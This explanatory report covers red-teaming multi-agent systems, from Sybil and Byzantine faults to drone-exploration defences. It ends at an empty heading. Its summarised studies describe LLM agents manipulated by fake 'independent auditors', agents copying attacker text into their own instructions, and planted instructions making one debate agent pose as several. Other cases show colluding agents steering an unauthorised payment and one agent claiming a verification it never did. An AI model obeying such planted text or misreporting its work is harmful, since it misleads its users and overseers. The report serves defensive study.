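# Red-teaming multi-agent coordination systems: false reports, message storms, communications blackouts and compound failures

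## What is a multi-agent coordination system, and what does red-teaming one involve?

A multi-agent coordination system is a group of agents that divide a task among themselves by exchanging messages and keeping a shared record of the work. An agent here is a robot, vehicle or program that takes in information, makes decisions and acts with some autonomy. Examples include drones that search a disaster area together and programs that jointly write and check software, each running on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text. Red-teaming a coordination system means attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission, and measuring what happens, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before a real attacker finds them.

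Most of the ideas come from two older disciplines. Dependability engineering deals with computers that break down, and computer security deals with people who attack them. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give both a single vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), and their terms apply to drones and LLM programs with little change. LLM agents add a newer difficulty because they often write to each other in ordinary prose, whereas conventional distributed systems mostly exchange structured messages that a receiver can check field by field. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Messages Go Wrong* that a damaged prose message can remain perfectly readable, so the receiving agent carries on with whatever is left of it.

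### The parts of a team

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines a system as multi-agent if it has more than one agent and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents may be linked by a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain language, or a file that both read and write. The file is easy to overlook, but it matters because two agents that never exchange a message can still mislead each other through it. A team consists of agents, messages and a shared record (the common map, task list or memory). Many teams also have a coordinator, an agent or service that assigns the work.

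Testing each agent alone does not show whether the team is safe. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecasting agent that misreads a bar chart and reports 10,500 units as 105,000. A purchasing agent then does its own job correctly, but orders materials for the larger figure and pays a premium for fast delivery. There is still little experience with such teams in service. The firms that the same group consulted for its 2026 study rarely connected agents by design, although coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were an exception.

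Teams also differ in who passes information to whom. In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next, so a single break stops information from getting through. For example, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its findings to a verifier, and the verifier reports to the agent that makes the decision. In a hierarchy, a supervisor divides up the work and collects the results. The members often see only their own piece, so if the supervisor divides the job badly, all their work suffers. In a network with several paths, information can reach the same agent by more than one route. Zhou and colleagues built a very small one by adding a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent in a chain. In their experiments, this arrangement completed many tasks that failed in the chain and the hierarchy. But extra routes also carry extra copies of messages and give an intruder more places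 to join.

### An invented rescue team

This report uses an invented team as its running example. A river has flooded a valley town. Eight drones, numbered 1 to 8, search from the air, and two ground vehicles, A and B, fetch people. Vehicle B carries the only stretcher. The coordinator is a program at the command post. The drones, vehicles and coordinator share an incident map, which also takes reports from the public through a phone app. The coordinator sends a vehicle to an incident once a drone has seen it or three members of the public have reported it. Orders follow a hierarchy, but radio messages travel over a network, so a drone out of range of the command post passes its messages through any other drone within reach.

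Suppose Drone 4 films two people on a roof. Their rescue depends on six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. *Sighting.* Drone 4's software marks two people and attaches a position. The report can be false before anyone sends it: the software may take a chimney for a person, or somebody may have put a dummy on the roof.
2. *Sending.* Drone 4 sends the position, the time and the number of people under its identity, the name or key that marks its messages. Anyone who steals the key can fake a sighting by Drone 4. On the public app no theft is necessary, because one person can open several accounts.
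3. *Relay.* Drone 2 passes the message on. The message can vanish, arrive late or lose its last lines, and a hostile relay can alter the position. If Drone 4 receives no acknowledgement it sends again, and the command post may end up with two copies.
4. *Recording.* The map opens an incident. A second copy, or a neighbour's report that places the same roof forty metres away, can open another. An old message that arrives late can overwrite a newer position.
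5. *Dispatch.* The coordinator orders Vehicle A to go. The order can get lost, an attacker can forge one, and a repeated order that reaches Vehicle B gives one task two owners.
6. *Confirmation.* Vehicle A reports that it has collected two people, and the coordinator closes the incident. If that report goes missing, Vehicle B makes a wasted journey. If someone forges it, the incident closes with the people still on the roof.

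The forged confirmation is the nastiest of these, because the map then looks exactly as it should.

### Crash, omission, delay and arbitrary fault

For an agent receiving messages, the troubles in that list take four forms. In a crash, the sending agent stops and sends nothing more. In an omission, it keeps running but particular messages never arrive. In a delay, messages arrive too late. In an arbitrary fault, the agent may do anything, including sending wrong positions or contradictory messages to different agents. Engineers also call this a Byzantine fault, after the treacherous generals in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that different users perceive differently.

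The command post can't easily tell a crash from an omission or a delay, because in each case it sees only that Drone 4 has gone quiet. A receiver can detect a missing message only by waiting for a fixed time, and Lamport and colleagues state how long that must be. Let μ be the longest time that a message takes to produce and deliver, and τ the largest difference between two clocks. A message that a healthy agent starts to produce at time T must then arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. If μ is two seconds and τ is half a second, the coordinator can treat the message as missing 2.5 seconds after T. But a radio link in a flooded valley has no guaranteed longest delay. With a short limit the coordinator treats healthy drones as failed, and with a long one it is slow to notice real failures while people wait on roofs.

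Arbitrary faults are harder still. Suppose the coordinator and the two vehicles must agree on whether to cross a weakened bridge. The coordinator orders Vehicle A to cross, but Vehicle B then tells A that its own order was to wait. Either B is faulty and misreports its order, or the coordinator is faulty and gave two different orders. A cannot tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. Since the coordinator may be sound, A has to follow the order it received, and B has to follow its own order for the same reason. If the coordinator is the faulty one, A crosses and B waits.

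*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that tolerating m arbitrary faults requires at least 3m + 1 members when messages carry no signature. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four processors, not the three that engineers had generally assumed were enough. The rescue team has eleven members, counting the coordinator, so it could tolerate three faulty ones. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3m + 1 requirement. However, if Drone 4 sends a wrong position, even a perfect agreement procedure guarantees only that everyone uses the same wrong position.

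### Accident and attack

Any of the four forms can happen by accident or be caused deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues write that "a malicious external fault is an attack", which succeeds only if the system already has a vulnerability it can exploit. They also include operators who deliberately break a procedure without meaning harm, for instance by switching off a check to speed up dispatch.

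Intent matters to the defender because accidental faults occur regardless of the defence, whereas an adversary who knows the defence can choose a fault that gets past it. Lamport and colleagues describe a signature scheme that illustrates the difference. Each message is a number M smaller than P, where P is a power of two, and each sender has a secret odd number K. The signature is the remainder after dividing M × K by P. A processor that malfunctions at random has roughly one chance in P of producing a valid signature, which for P = 2³² is about one in four billion.

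An adversary can calculate the secret key instead of guessing it. Suppose P = 16, the key K = 7 and the message M = 3. The product of K and M is 21, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by P, so the signature is 5. An eavesdropper who hears the message and its signature, and knows the method, looks for a number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 16. That number is 11, since 3 times 11 is 33. Multiplying the signature by 11 gives 55, which leaves remainder 7, the secret key. The eavesdropper can then sign anything as Drone 4. A larger P makes accidental forgery rarer but hardly slows this attack. Designing signatures that withstand what Lamport and colleagues call malicious intelligence is a cryptography problem. Even a sound signature does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later, so they recommend adding sequence numbers.

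The team's rule of three public reports has a similar flaw. If one caller in twenty is mistaken, and their mistakes are independent, three callers will all be mistaken once in 8,000 times. But one person with three accounts can send three false reports whenever they want.

Assuming the worst everywhere requires many messages and adds complexity, so a designer has to decide which faults to expect, and can decide wrongly. The general solution by Lamport and colleagues can require (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − m − 1) messages among n members with m traitors. For the eleven-member team with three traitors, that is 5,040 messages to settle a single order, although combining messages would reduce the number. Avižienis and colleagues warn that the added redundancy and complexity can make a system less dependable overall.

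### Red-teaming, fault injection and ordinary testing

Testers use three kinds of trial to look for such mistakes. In an ordinary test, they run the system on chosen inputs and check the results against the specification. For example, if Drone 4 reports a clean sighting, Vehicle A should set off for the right roof. In fault injection, they deliberately introduce faults, such as dropping every fifth message from Drone 4 or delaying each one by ten seconds, and observe what happens.

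A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines red-teaming as any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour and measures the results in order to improve defences. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. Penetration testing is narrower than either, since it looks for ways around the security features of a particular application, system or network. A red team testing the rescue team might be given the dispatch rules and an afternoon to achieve a goal, such as drawing both vehicles away from the east bank. It would soon notice the rule about three public reports.

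Red-teaming overlaps with fault-injection testing because red teams often inject faults. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) list both kinds of test for LLM teams. "Chaos engineering" deliberately delays or corrupts messages, while other tests plant attacker agents in the team and measure how far their misinformation spreads. Injecting the same fault many times yields a failure rate for that fault under those conditions, whereas a successful red team shows that a route to failure exists. That is worth knowing even if the route is rare by accident, because an adversary would take it every time. A red team that finds no route has shown less, since a better team might have found one.

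### From source to outcome

When a trial turns up a failure, somebody has to trace it. Zhou and colleagues divide the course of a communication fault into four stages: the source of the disturbance, the symptom at the receiving agent, the consequence for the team's work and the outcome of the task. For example, the source might be a loose antenna on Drone 2. The symptom is a message that reaches the coordinator without its last line, in which Drone 2 reported that one of the two people cannot walk. The consequence is that the coordinator sends Vehicle A, which has no stretcher. The outcome is that an injured person waits for Vehicle B.

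Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a failure occurs when the service itself goes wrong. One component's failure then becomes a fault for the next, which is how a loose antenna can affect the coordinator.

One source can produce several symptoms, and several sources can produce the same symptom. A delay may show up as a late message or a time-out, but a time-out may also come from lost packets or a brief break in the network. Some symptoms are harmless. If Drone 5 flies over the same roof and reports the injury, the missing line does no harm. A tester therefore needs to record symptoms to learn why the team failed, and outcomes to avoid counting harmless symptoms as failures.

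Defences can act early or late in this chain. Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure from controls that detect one under way and limit the damage. The late kind depends on somebody noticing, which makes silent failures especially awkward: they raise no error or alarm when the fault takes effect. (Avižienis and colleagues call these "unsignaled", and use "silent" for a system that has stopped delivering any service at all.)

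This report treats four types of failure separately. False reports include Sybil reports, in which one party uses several identities to look like several sources. A message storm is growth in traffic, deliberate or accidental, that uses up the capacity the team needs for its task. In a communications blackout, some or all agents cannot exchange messages for a time. A compound failure is two or more faults or attacks that overlap and interact.

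Some of the defences have specific names. A plausibility check tests a report against physics, the agent's own observations or other evidence. Quarantine means keeping a report without acting on it until someone confirms the report or its sender. Deduplication means recognising repeats and counting them once. A scope-gated write is a change to the shared record that goes through only if it lies within the sender's permitted area, fields, task and time. The sender cannot switch this rule off. An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as no task having two owners.

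| Failure | What it damages first | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | The accuracy of the shared record | Control over who obtains an identity; plausibility checks; quarantine; scope-gated writes |
| Message storm | Radio and processing capacity, so that urgent reports wait | Deduplication; limits on sending and retrying; priority for urgent messages |
| Communications blackout | Agreement between agents, which work from different versions of the map | Alternative routes; rules for working alone; a procedure for merging records afterwards |
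| Compound failure | The defences, when one fault disables the protection against another | Defences with no weakness in common; monitoring of invariants; tests that combine faults |

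## How can one attacker pass as many independent witnesses?

One attacker can pass as many witnesses when new identities are easy to create and the receiver counts each as a separate party. The rescue team's coordinator counts them this way when it sends a vehicle in response to three public reports. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this trick its name and argued that no large system can rule it out unless a trusted authority controls who gets an identity.

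### Douceur's argument

Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual party at the far end of a connection, from an identity, the name under which it appears. The command post sees only accounts, and two accounts look the same whether one person or two people opened them. This matters because distributed systems often rely on redundancy for protection. They store a file in several places or put the same question to several members, which gives no protection if those members are really one entity.

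His model assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message arrives within a bounded time, and cryptography works, so each identity can have a key that nobody else can use. But a key shows only that two messages came from the same sender, and one party can generate a thousand keys.

Without an authority, the command post can test newcomers itself or take the word of members it has already accepted. A test must be a task that one party could not do on behalf of several. Douceur describes tests of communication, storage and computing power. In the computing test, the command post sends each account a different random number y. The account must find two more numbers, x and z, such that applying a hash function to x, y and z joined together gives a result ending in n binary zeros. A hash function is a calculation with an unpredictable output, so the account can only find x and z by trial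 and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The command post can check an answer with one calculation.

Honest members have unequal machines, so a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities. If the puzzle must be easy enough for an old phone to solve in ten seconds, a computer fifty times as fast can pass as fifty people in that time. The command post must also test everybody at once, because otherwise even the old phone can solve one puzzle after another and collect 360 accounts in an hour. But people in a flood do not all report at the same moment. A storage test can run indefinitely, because the command post can keep asking for fresh excerpts of the data it sent, but it takes up most of the phone's memory.

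If the app relies on vouching and accepts any account that three existing accounts recommend, three dishonest members can admit as many fakes as they like. One attacker with the computing power of four ordinary phones can do the same by first getting three accounts through the puzzle and then using them as referees. Even an attacker with a single weak phone can gain extra accounts if honest members set their puzzles at different times. With sixty honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of three in turn and end up with twenty accounts, each with three genuine referees. A system that could tolerate a third of its identities being faulty would then tolerate only a sixtieth of its actual parties being faulty.

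A defence of this kind works only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests simultaneously, and there are more referees than faulty parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Eight identical drones in one hangar come closer to meeting them, but their owner can issue the keys instead.

Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One of Douceur's examples is a system that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relies on the body that allocates those addresses. An app that allows one account per telephone number likewise relies on the telephone companies. Douceur warns that a seemingly unrelated change to such a mechanism can remove the protection. Few people would think to retest the app when a telephone company changes how it sells numbers.

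### Four fakes in a vote

Suppose Drone 8 is charging and the other seven drones vote on whether the river road is open. Five report that it is under water, and two that flew over it earlier report that it is open. The command post lets volunteers' drones join by announcing a name, so an attacker with a laptop announces Drones 9 to 12, which all vote "open". The vote is now six to five for "open", and Vehicle A drives towards the water. An attacker needs a − b + 1 fake drones to overturn an honest majority of a against b, which is four in this case.

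The four fakes are also too many for Byzantine agreement. With unsigned messages, tolerating f arbitrary faults takes at least 3f + 1 voters, so eleven voters can tolerate only three faults, and four would require thirteen voters. The procedure therefore cannot guarantee that the honest drones all reach the same decision.

Staying within the limit would not have saved the vote either. With three fakes there would be ten voters, the minimum the bound requires, and the vote would tie five to five. Byzantine agreement ensures that honest members reach a common decision, but it guarantees that they keep their initial view only if they all start with the same one, and these seven did not.

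Adding honest drones is a poor defense because an attacker can add fakes by changing a number in a script. If h is the number of honest voters and f the number of fakes, the condition h + f ≥ 3f + 1 becomes h ≥ 2f + 1, so four fakes require nine real drones, and each further fake requires two more. A designer can use the bound to work out how many faulty members a team of a given size can survive, but this is useful only if something else limits their number. Signatures remove the bound, but the team still votes six to five that the road is open, because each fake signs with its own valid key.

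### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, let one person create many identities with almost no effort. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone and listed about 17,000 human owners. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 per owner. Anyone could register agents in a loop with no rate limit, and humans could post as "agents" because the site had no way to check whether an account was run by an AI.

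Given that ratio, a thousand agents in agreement on Moltbook could belong to a thousand people or to a single person. This does not make the owners attackers, since running several agents is not dishonest and an average does not show how the accounts were spread among them. Even the figure of 17,000 owners may be too high, because the owner records that Wiz describes contained email addresses and X handles, and one person can have several of each.

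### Three auditors who confirmed each other

Identities that are easy to create do the most damage where agents treat agreement as proof. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 LLM agents acted for human users. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Every few minutes, a timer woke each agent, which could then post in a forum, send private messages, arrange meetings, pay and trade. As safeguards, agents voted each other's reputations up or down, agents with low scores lost access to certain tools, and each agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts.

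The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the standard procedure. Each wrote separately to a victim about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the request, so a victim who took the normally sensible step of asking one of them for a second opinion would get it from the attacker.

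Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with a report that named five agents it had corresponded with, summarised each conversation and gave timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that copied text from the attacker into its own standing instructions. This is worse than a leak because the attacker's text would then guide the agent's later behaviour. One agent claimed to have already completed the verification, but the system logs contained no record of it.

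A few agents refused, and one of them wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", which is roughly Douceur's argument. Elsewhere on the platform, one agent's manifesto on privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research presents this as an early sign of defence, but it is a questionable one to depend on because an attacker can write popular posts too.

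Microsoft Research does not say how many agents were approached or what proportion complied, so the study shows that the attack works on some agents but not how often. Microsoft has since said that even frontier models such as GPT-5 struggled in network settings. Newer models may do better, and a different kind of team provides some evidence on that.

### One agent that spoke as several

In a multi-agent debate, several LLM agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, showed that an attacker can add false witnesses to such a debate without opening any accounts. They planted instructions in outside data that one agent read, telling it to ignore the other agents, write a plausible but wrong solution, and repeat it under the heading the debate software used to introduce each agent's answer. The honest agents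 therefore mistook its single message for answers from several agents. The compromised agent also claimed very high confidence and attributed its answers to the most powerful and widely recognised agents.

Cui and Du measure a debate's safety margin as the number of agents with the right answer minus the number with a wrong one. In their main experiment, one of the four agents was compromised and invented two more. If the three honest agents start out right, the margin falls from two to zero, which is only a tie. The count alone therefore does not explain the results, and the claims of confidence and status may have contributed.

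The debate's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. The attack succeeded 56.66% of the time on average on the two easier arithmetic sets, compared with 6.67% for an earlier attack that tries to trap agents in a loop. The agents also produced about three times as much text. Reducing the compromised share from one agent in four to one in six did not weaken the attack, whereas a smaller faulty share makes classical agreement easier.

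Some of the lost accuracy may come from losing the group's strongest agent at arithmetic. The compromised agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, while the others used a weaker model. Without any attack, the mixed team averaged 93.33% on arithmetic, which Cui and Du put at about 56% better than four of the weaker agents alone. The size of the drop is also uncertain because accuracies such as 26.67%, 46.67% and 86.67% are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests small sets of questions. When Cui and Du used identical agents, accuracy on the logic questions fell from 94% to 78%, a smaller drop but one that is harder to attribute to the loss of a stronger agent.

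Newer models were much more resistant in one test. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put three colluding agents into a debate of five, so the attacker controlled a majority. This turned 28.3% of previously correct answers wrong with GPT-4o, compared with 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The test had 100 questions, so the two newer models differ by only a handful of answers. When the three liars each chose their own wrong answer instead of agreeing on one, they flipped only 11.3% of GPT-4o's correct answers.

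The debate resisted the attack partly because a separate LLM agent, the orchestrator, decided the outcome by weighing the answers and their supporting evidence rather than counting votes. In one case, the attackers had planted fabricated documents with three of the five agents, and the orchestrator still chose the minority's correct answer. At most 3.26% of honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it. But when Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator itself, every answer that had been right became wrong.

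The earlier results still stand, because the three liars in this test each spoke once under their own names, whereas Cui and Du's agent invented colleagues. Resistance on factual questions also didn't carry over to every action. In one office task, instructions hidden in a file led two of five agents to recommend a payment that nobody had authorised. After the debate, all five recommended it, and the system made the payment.

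### Ways to limit identities

A designer can make agents harder to persuade, or can limit how many identities an attacker gets. There are four main ways to limit identities, and they fail under different conditions.

| Control | What four fake voters require | Burden on honest members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed membership | Four stolen keys, or a dishonest issuer | Somebody must enrol each member | Stolen keys; strangers cannot join |
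| A cost per identity | Four times the fee, puzzle or waiting time | Everyone pays, including those least able to | Wealthy attackers and valuable targets |
| One identity per person | Four people who lend or sell their names | Identity checks and loss of anonymity | Borrowed names; people who run many agents |
| An accountable owner | An owner who accepts the risk, or a false one | Records, and blame for an agent's mistakes | Punishment comes after the damage |

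Signed membership suits the drones. The rescue service loads a key into each one before the flood season, and the coordinator ignores any drone whose key is not on its list, so drones 9 to 12 never get a vote. How easily other systems can do this depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems under one organisation, federations that share rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can issue its own keys. A federation first has to agree on whose keys count, and in an open environment there may be nobody to decide. The keys also need to be protected. Moltbook's open database held login tokens for every registered agent, so an intruder could have impersonated any of them without creating an account.

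Charging for each identity requires no membership list. If each account costs c, overturning the road vote costs 4c, which deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the attack is worth to them. It probably won't for someone who wants to divert an ambulance. Douceur makes a similar objection to computing puzzles: a well-equipped attacker can still create some false identities, which is especially serious where a few can do great harm.

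Reputation systems slow an attacker down because each account must behave well for some time before anyone listens to it. *MiniRep* (2026) explains why they work poorly for debates between agents. Ordinary reputation systems rate the outcome of a transaction between two parties, but a debate yields only one combined answer, with no record of how much each agent contributed. A successful attack also produces an answer that looks reasonable, so the dishonest agents keep their good reputations.

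Limiting each person to one identity means checking that people are distinct, which generally requires some contact in the physical world, as Douceur noted, such as an official who compares a face with a passport. The limit also suits agents badly, because one owner may properly run many, as the rescue service does with its eleven. A better rule in such cases is to let each owner have as many agents as it likes but count them as one witness when independence matters.

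Linking each agent to an accountable owner makes misusing identities risky but doesn't limit their number. It works best against people who have something to lose and expect to be caught. It can also lead to the wrong person being blamed, as another of the Microsoft Research attacks shows. The attacker persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some with invented evidence of their own. The first agent's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the record connected it to the attacker. The agents were not fakes, so a limit on fake identities would not have prevented most of the comments.

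### The case for open membership

All these controls keep some honest people out, and in a flood those may be the people with the best view. A woman on a roof with a neighbour's phone can't show a passport, and she shouldn't have to wait for her new account to earn a reputation. Others won't report if they must give their names. A closed list also makes its issuer a single point of failure. If flooding disables the computer that issues keys, a neighbouring town's drones can't join the search.

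Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about software agents in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*. They expect much of the benefit to come from agents that work for different people and arrange things directly, so their owners don't have to read and relay every message. A system that admits only its own agents loses that benefit.

The rescue team could let anyone report but let only signed members decide. Three public reports would then send a drone to look, and a vehicle would follow only if the drone confirmed them. Genuine callers would wait longer, and the attacker could tie up the drones instead, which is easier. If each look takes four minutes, eight drones can make at most 120 an hour, and one person with a script can send more false reports than that.

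### When a valid member lies

Even a closed team with perfect keys has to deal with members who send false reports. A valid signature on a report that the river road is under water shows that the holder of a certain key sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the road is flooded.

Chugh and colleagues tested this with agents that arranged meetings between a professor and students. No agent needed a false identity. In one test, a known participant falsely told another that its existing appointment had been cancelled. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the lie worked every time, whether the professor's agent deceived the student's or the reverse. With Claude Opus 4.8 in one of the roles, it worked in 20% to 30% of runs, though the researchers had refined their attack on GPT-5.4 and think further refinement might have raised that figure. Some agents changed the calendar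 even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation. Chugh and colleagues also point out that a sender may lack authority over what it announces. For example, a course instructor's agent can announce a new deadline, but a student's agent has no authority to do so, even if it signs its message correctly.

Signed membership still helps a good deal. A lying drone gets one vote instead of five, and if it signs two contradictory reports, anyone who holds both can prove it. Signed membership also limits the number of liars, so the 3f + 1 bound becomes usable again. But two honest drones may sign separate reports that both come from the same mistaken caller, leaving the team with only one source. And if Drone 4 alone reports that the road is clear, the coordinator can use its signature to assign blame later, but somebody has to check the road to find out whether the report is true before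 Vehicle A leaves.

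## Can agents catch false reports by checking them against what they observe?

Agents can catch many false reports by looking for themselves, provided that an honest agent sees the place in question. Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, tested this with teams of simulated drones exploring 70 offices, warehouses, forests, tunnels, caves and multi-storey buildings. In most of the missions, an attacker controlled one drone and used it to pose as several more. The honest drones could rely only on their own sensors and maps, because they had no keys or signatures.

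### How fake teammates end a search early

Exploring drones fly to frontiers, the edges between mapped and unmapped space. Each drone announces which frontier it is heading for, and for the next 15 seconds the others avoid any frontier within six metres of it. The drones also share their maps so that they don't explore the same room twice. A fake teammate exploits both arrangements by claiming a frontier, which keeps the honest drones away, and then sending an invented scan that makes the space beyond the frontier look explored or walled off.

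Suppose the rescue team's drones are searching a flooded hospital. A fake Drone 9 says it is heading to the east wing, then reports a wall across the entrance. The real drones find nothing left to explore there and move on, so nobody looks for the patients inside. In one simulated office, four fake drones caused the search to end after 233 seconds with 28% of the space unseen. Such a failure is silent because no drone crashes and no message goes missing.

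Mahesh and colleagues tried five attackers:

- *Weak.* All the fakes appear at the start and send random scans.
- *Strong.* The fakes join one at a time and report plausible rooms. The attacker also puts their names on 80% of the genuine map data it forwards, so most of what they send is true. Once most of the team has rejected a fake, a new one replaces it.
- *Stealth.* This attacker behaves like the strong one, but its fakes only go where no honest drone can see at that moment.
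- *Targeted.* Each fake goes to the opening with the most unexplored space behind it, such as a shaft to the next floor, and reports a wall across it.
- *Shadow.* This attacker behaves like the targeted one, but each fake gives a position 0.3 metres from a real drone.

The crudest attacker did the most damage to a team with no defence. Eight weak fakes left 25% of a map unexplored on average, compared with 9% for eight stealth fakes. The weak fakes left much more unexplored in offices (45%) and tunnels (35%) than in warehouses (12%) and forests (8%), because in offices and tunnels a few openings lead to everything else. In three-storey buildings, four targeted fakes cut the explored share to 82.3% on average. In the worst case, the team explored only 34.6% and hardly got beyond the ground floor.

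### Auditing the map

The first defence is an audit. Each drone divides its map into cells 20 centimetres across and records which identity reported each one. When it later sees a cell, it compares what it sees with the report. It counts a mismatched report as wrong only if it has seen at least 70% of the area around the cell, and if neither it nor a teammate it trusts has reported the same value within two cells. These conditions allow for sensor noise and slightly misplaced edges.

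To decide how many wrong cells are too many, the drone estimates the identity's true error rate. It starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n checks, c of which found an error, its estimate follows the distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c). Once a second, the drone calculates the probability that the rate is above 2%. If that probability exceeds 0.99, it revokes the identity, which means it stops trusting the identity, deletes everything the identity sent and asks the neighbours to send their maps again.

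The probability equals the chance of getting at most c errors in n + 1 tries when each try has a 2% chance of error. With 100 checks, there are 101 tries, and the chance of at most five errors is 0.984, which is too low to trigger revocation. The chance of at most six is 0.996, so the sixth wrong cell triggers it. With 1,000 checks, the trigger is the 31st wrong cell. The tolerated share of wrong cells falls from 5% to 3% because the share of errors that occur by chance varies less over more checks.

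The formula alone does not keep a drone from revoking an identity on little evidence, although Mahesh and colleagues say the rule does. Before any checks, it puts the probability of an error rate above 2% at 0.98, since 98% of the possible rates lie above 2%. A single wrong cell among the first six is then enough for revocation. A drone will usually have far more than six checks when it runs the test, because its camera sees many cells at once, but a designer who borrows the rule should still add a minimum number of checks.

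With four fakes, the audit brought the explored share back to between 99.4% and 99.8%, but it was less successful at cleaning up the maps. The strong and stealth attackers still left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells in each honest drone's map, probably because much of their data was genuine and the false data was internally consistent.

### Looking for a body

A fake identity has no physical drone behind it, so the next defence is a presence check. If an identity reports a position in clear view, the observing drone looks for another drone there, allowing for how far the sender could have flown since it sent the message. The observer revokes the identity once it calculates a probability above 99% that the drone is missing over half the time. By the same arithmetic as before, an identity with no sightings is revoked after the sixth failed look. The simulation assumes that a drone detects another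 drone that is present 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing an honest drone six times in a row is one in a million.

This defence also lets trusted identities vouch for what others report. A drone trusts an identity after checking at least 2,000 of its cells and finding no more than 1% wrong. The combination left fewer false cells than the audit alone against the strong attacker, but more than twice as many against the stealth attacker in offices. Stealth fakes avoid every camera, so the presence check never applied to them. Mahesh and colleagues think the fakes earned trust with genuine data and then vouched for each other's false walls.

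The third defence therefore does not trust an identity until the drone has seen that identity's body at least once. It also audits walls separately, because a few fake walls can close off a route while barely raising an identity's overall error rate if nearly everything else it sends is correct. This defence removed nearly all the false cells from the office maps but left about 40,000 per map in the tunnels.

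Quarantine, the fourth defence, was the first to deal with the strong and stealth attackers. A drone uses nothing from an identity until it has seen that identity's body, or until two other drones whose bodies it has seen report seeing it. The table shows how many false cells were left in a typical honest drone's map after an attack with four fakes. Each defence includes the ones to its left.

| Attack | No defence | Audit | Presence check | Trust after a sighting | Quarantine | No attack, no defence |
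|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, offices | 17,496 | 2,445 | 1,152 | 164 | 53 | 60 |
| Stealth, offices | 11,232 | 935 | 2,168 | 206 | 65 | 60 |
| Strong, tunnels | 122,971 | 66,507 | 54,662 | 38,925 | 120 | 107 |
| Stealth, tunnels | 124,418 | 59,800 | 58,618 | 42,423 | 116 | 107 |

### Fakes beside real drones, and colluders

Seeing a drone confirms that one is there, but not that it sent the message. The shadow attacker exploits this by placing its fakes next to real drones, and it got 782 false cells per map past the quarantine, and 38,528 in the tunnels. Something similar probably happened by accident in crowded spaces. The quarantine left too many false cells in three of the ten caves, and about twice the normal number in teams of 16 drones.

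The last defence ties each body to one identity. If several identities claim the same body, the observing drone assigns it to the one whose reported position is closest and counts the others as absent. A real drone reports its own position, so it is a closer match than a fake reporting a position 0.3 metres away. This defence cut the shadow attacker's false cells to 57, about the same as without an attack, and also fixed the problems in the caves and with the larger teams.

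The margin is small, however. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a drone covers 0.3 metres in a fifth of a second, so if its position message is slightly old, the reported position can be as far from its body as the fake one. An attacker could also report the exact position the real drone last broadcast, or one slightly ahead of it, but Mahesh and colleagues did not test this. If the body is assigned to the fake, the real drone counts as missing from then on, because the assignment is permanent. They made assignments permanent because ones that expired after five seconds let through up to 3,253 false cells per map in trials, compared with at most 61 for permanent ones.

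Collusion remains the main gap. When two compromised drones ran four fakes each, the quarantine restored exploration but left 1,386 false cells per map. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that each attacker vouched for the other's fakes, which would supply the two witnesses the quarantine requires, but they did not isolate the cause or try the one-body rule against colluders. Requiring three witnesses would stop two colluders who vouch only under their real identities, but honest newcomers would wait longer for confirmation.

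The compromised drone in these tests never sent false reports under its own name. If it did, checking that the sender physically exists would not expose it, because the drone is real, and the audit would be the only remaining defense.

### Delays and honest drones revoked by mistake

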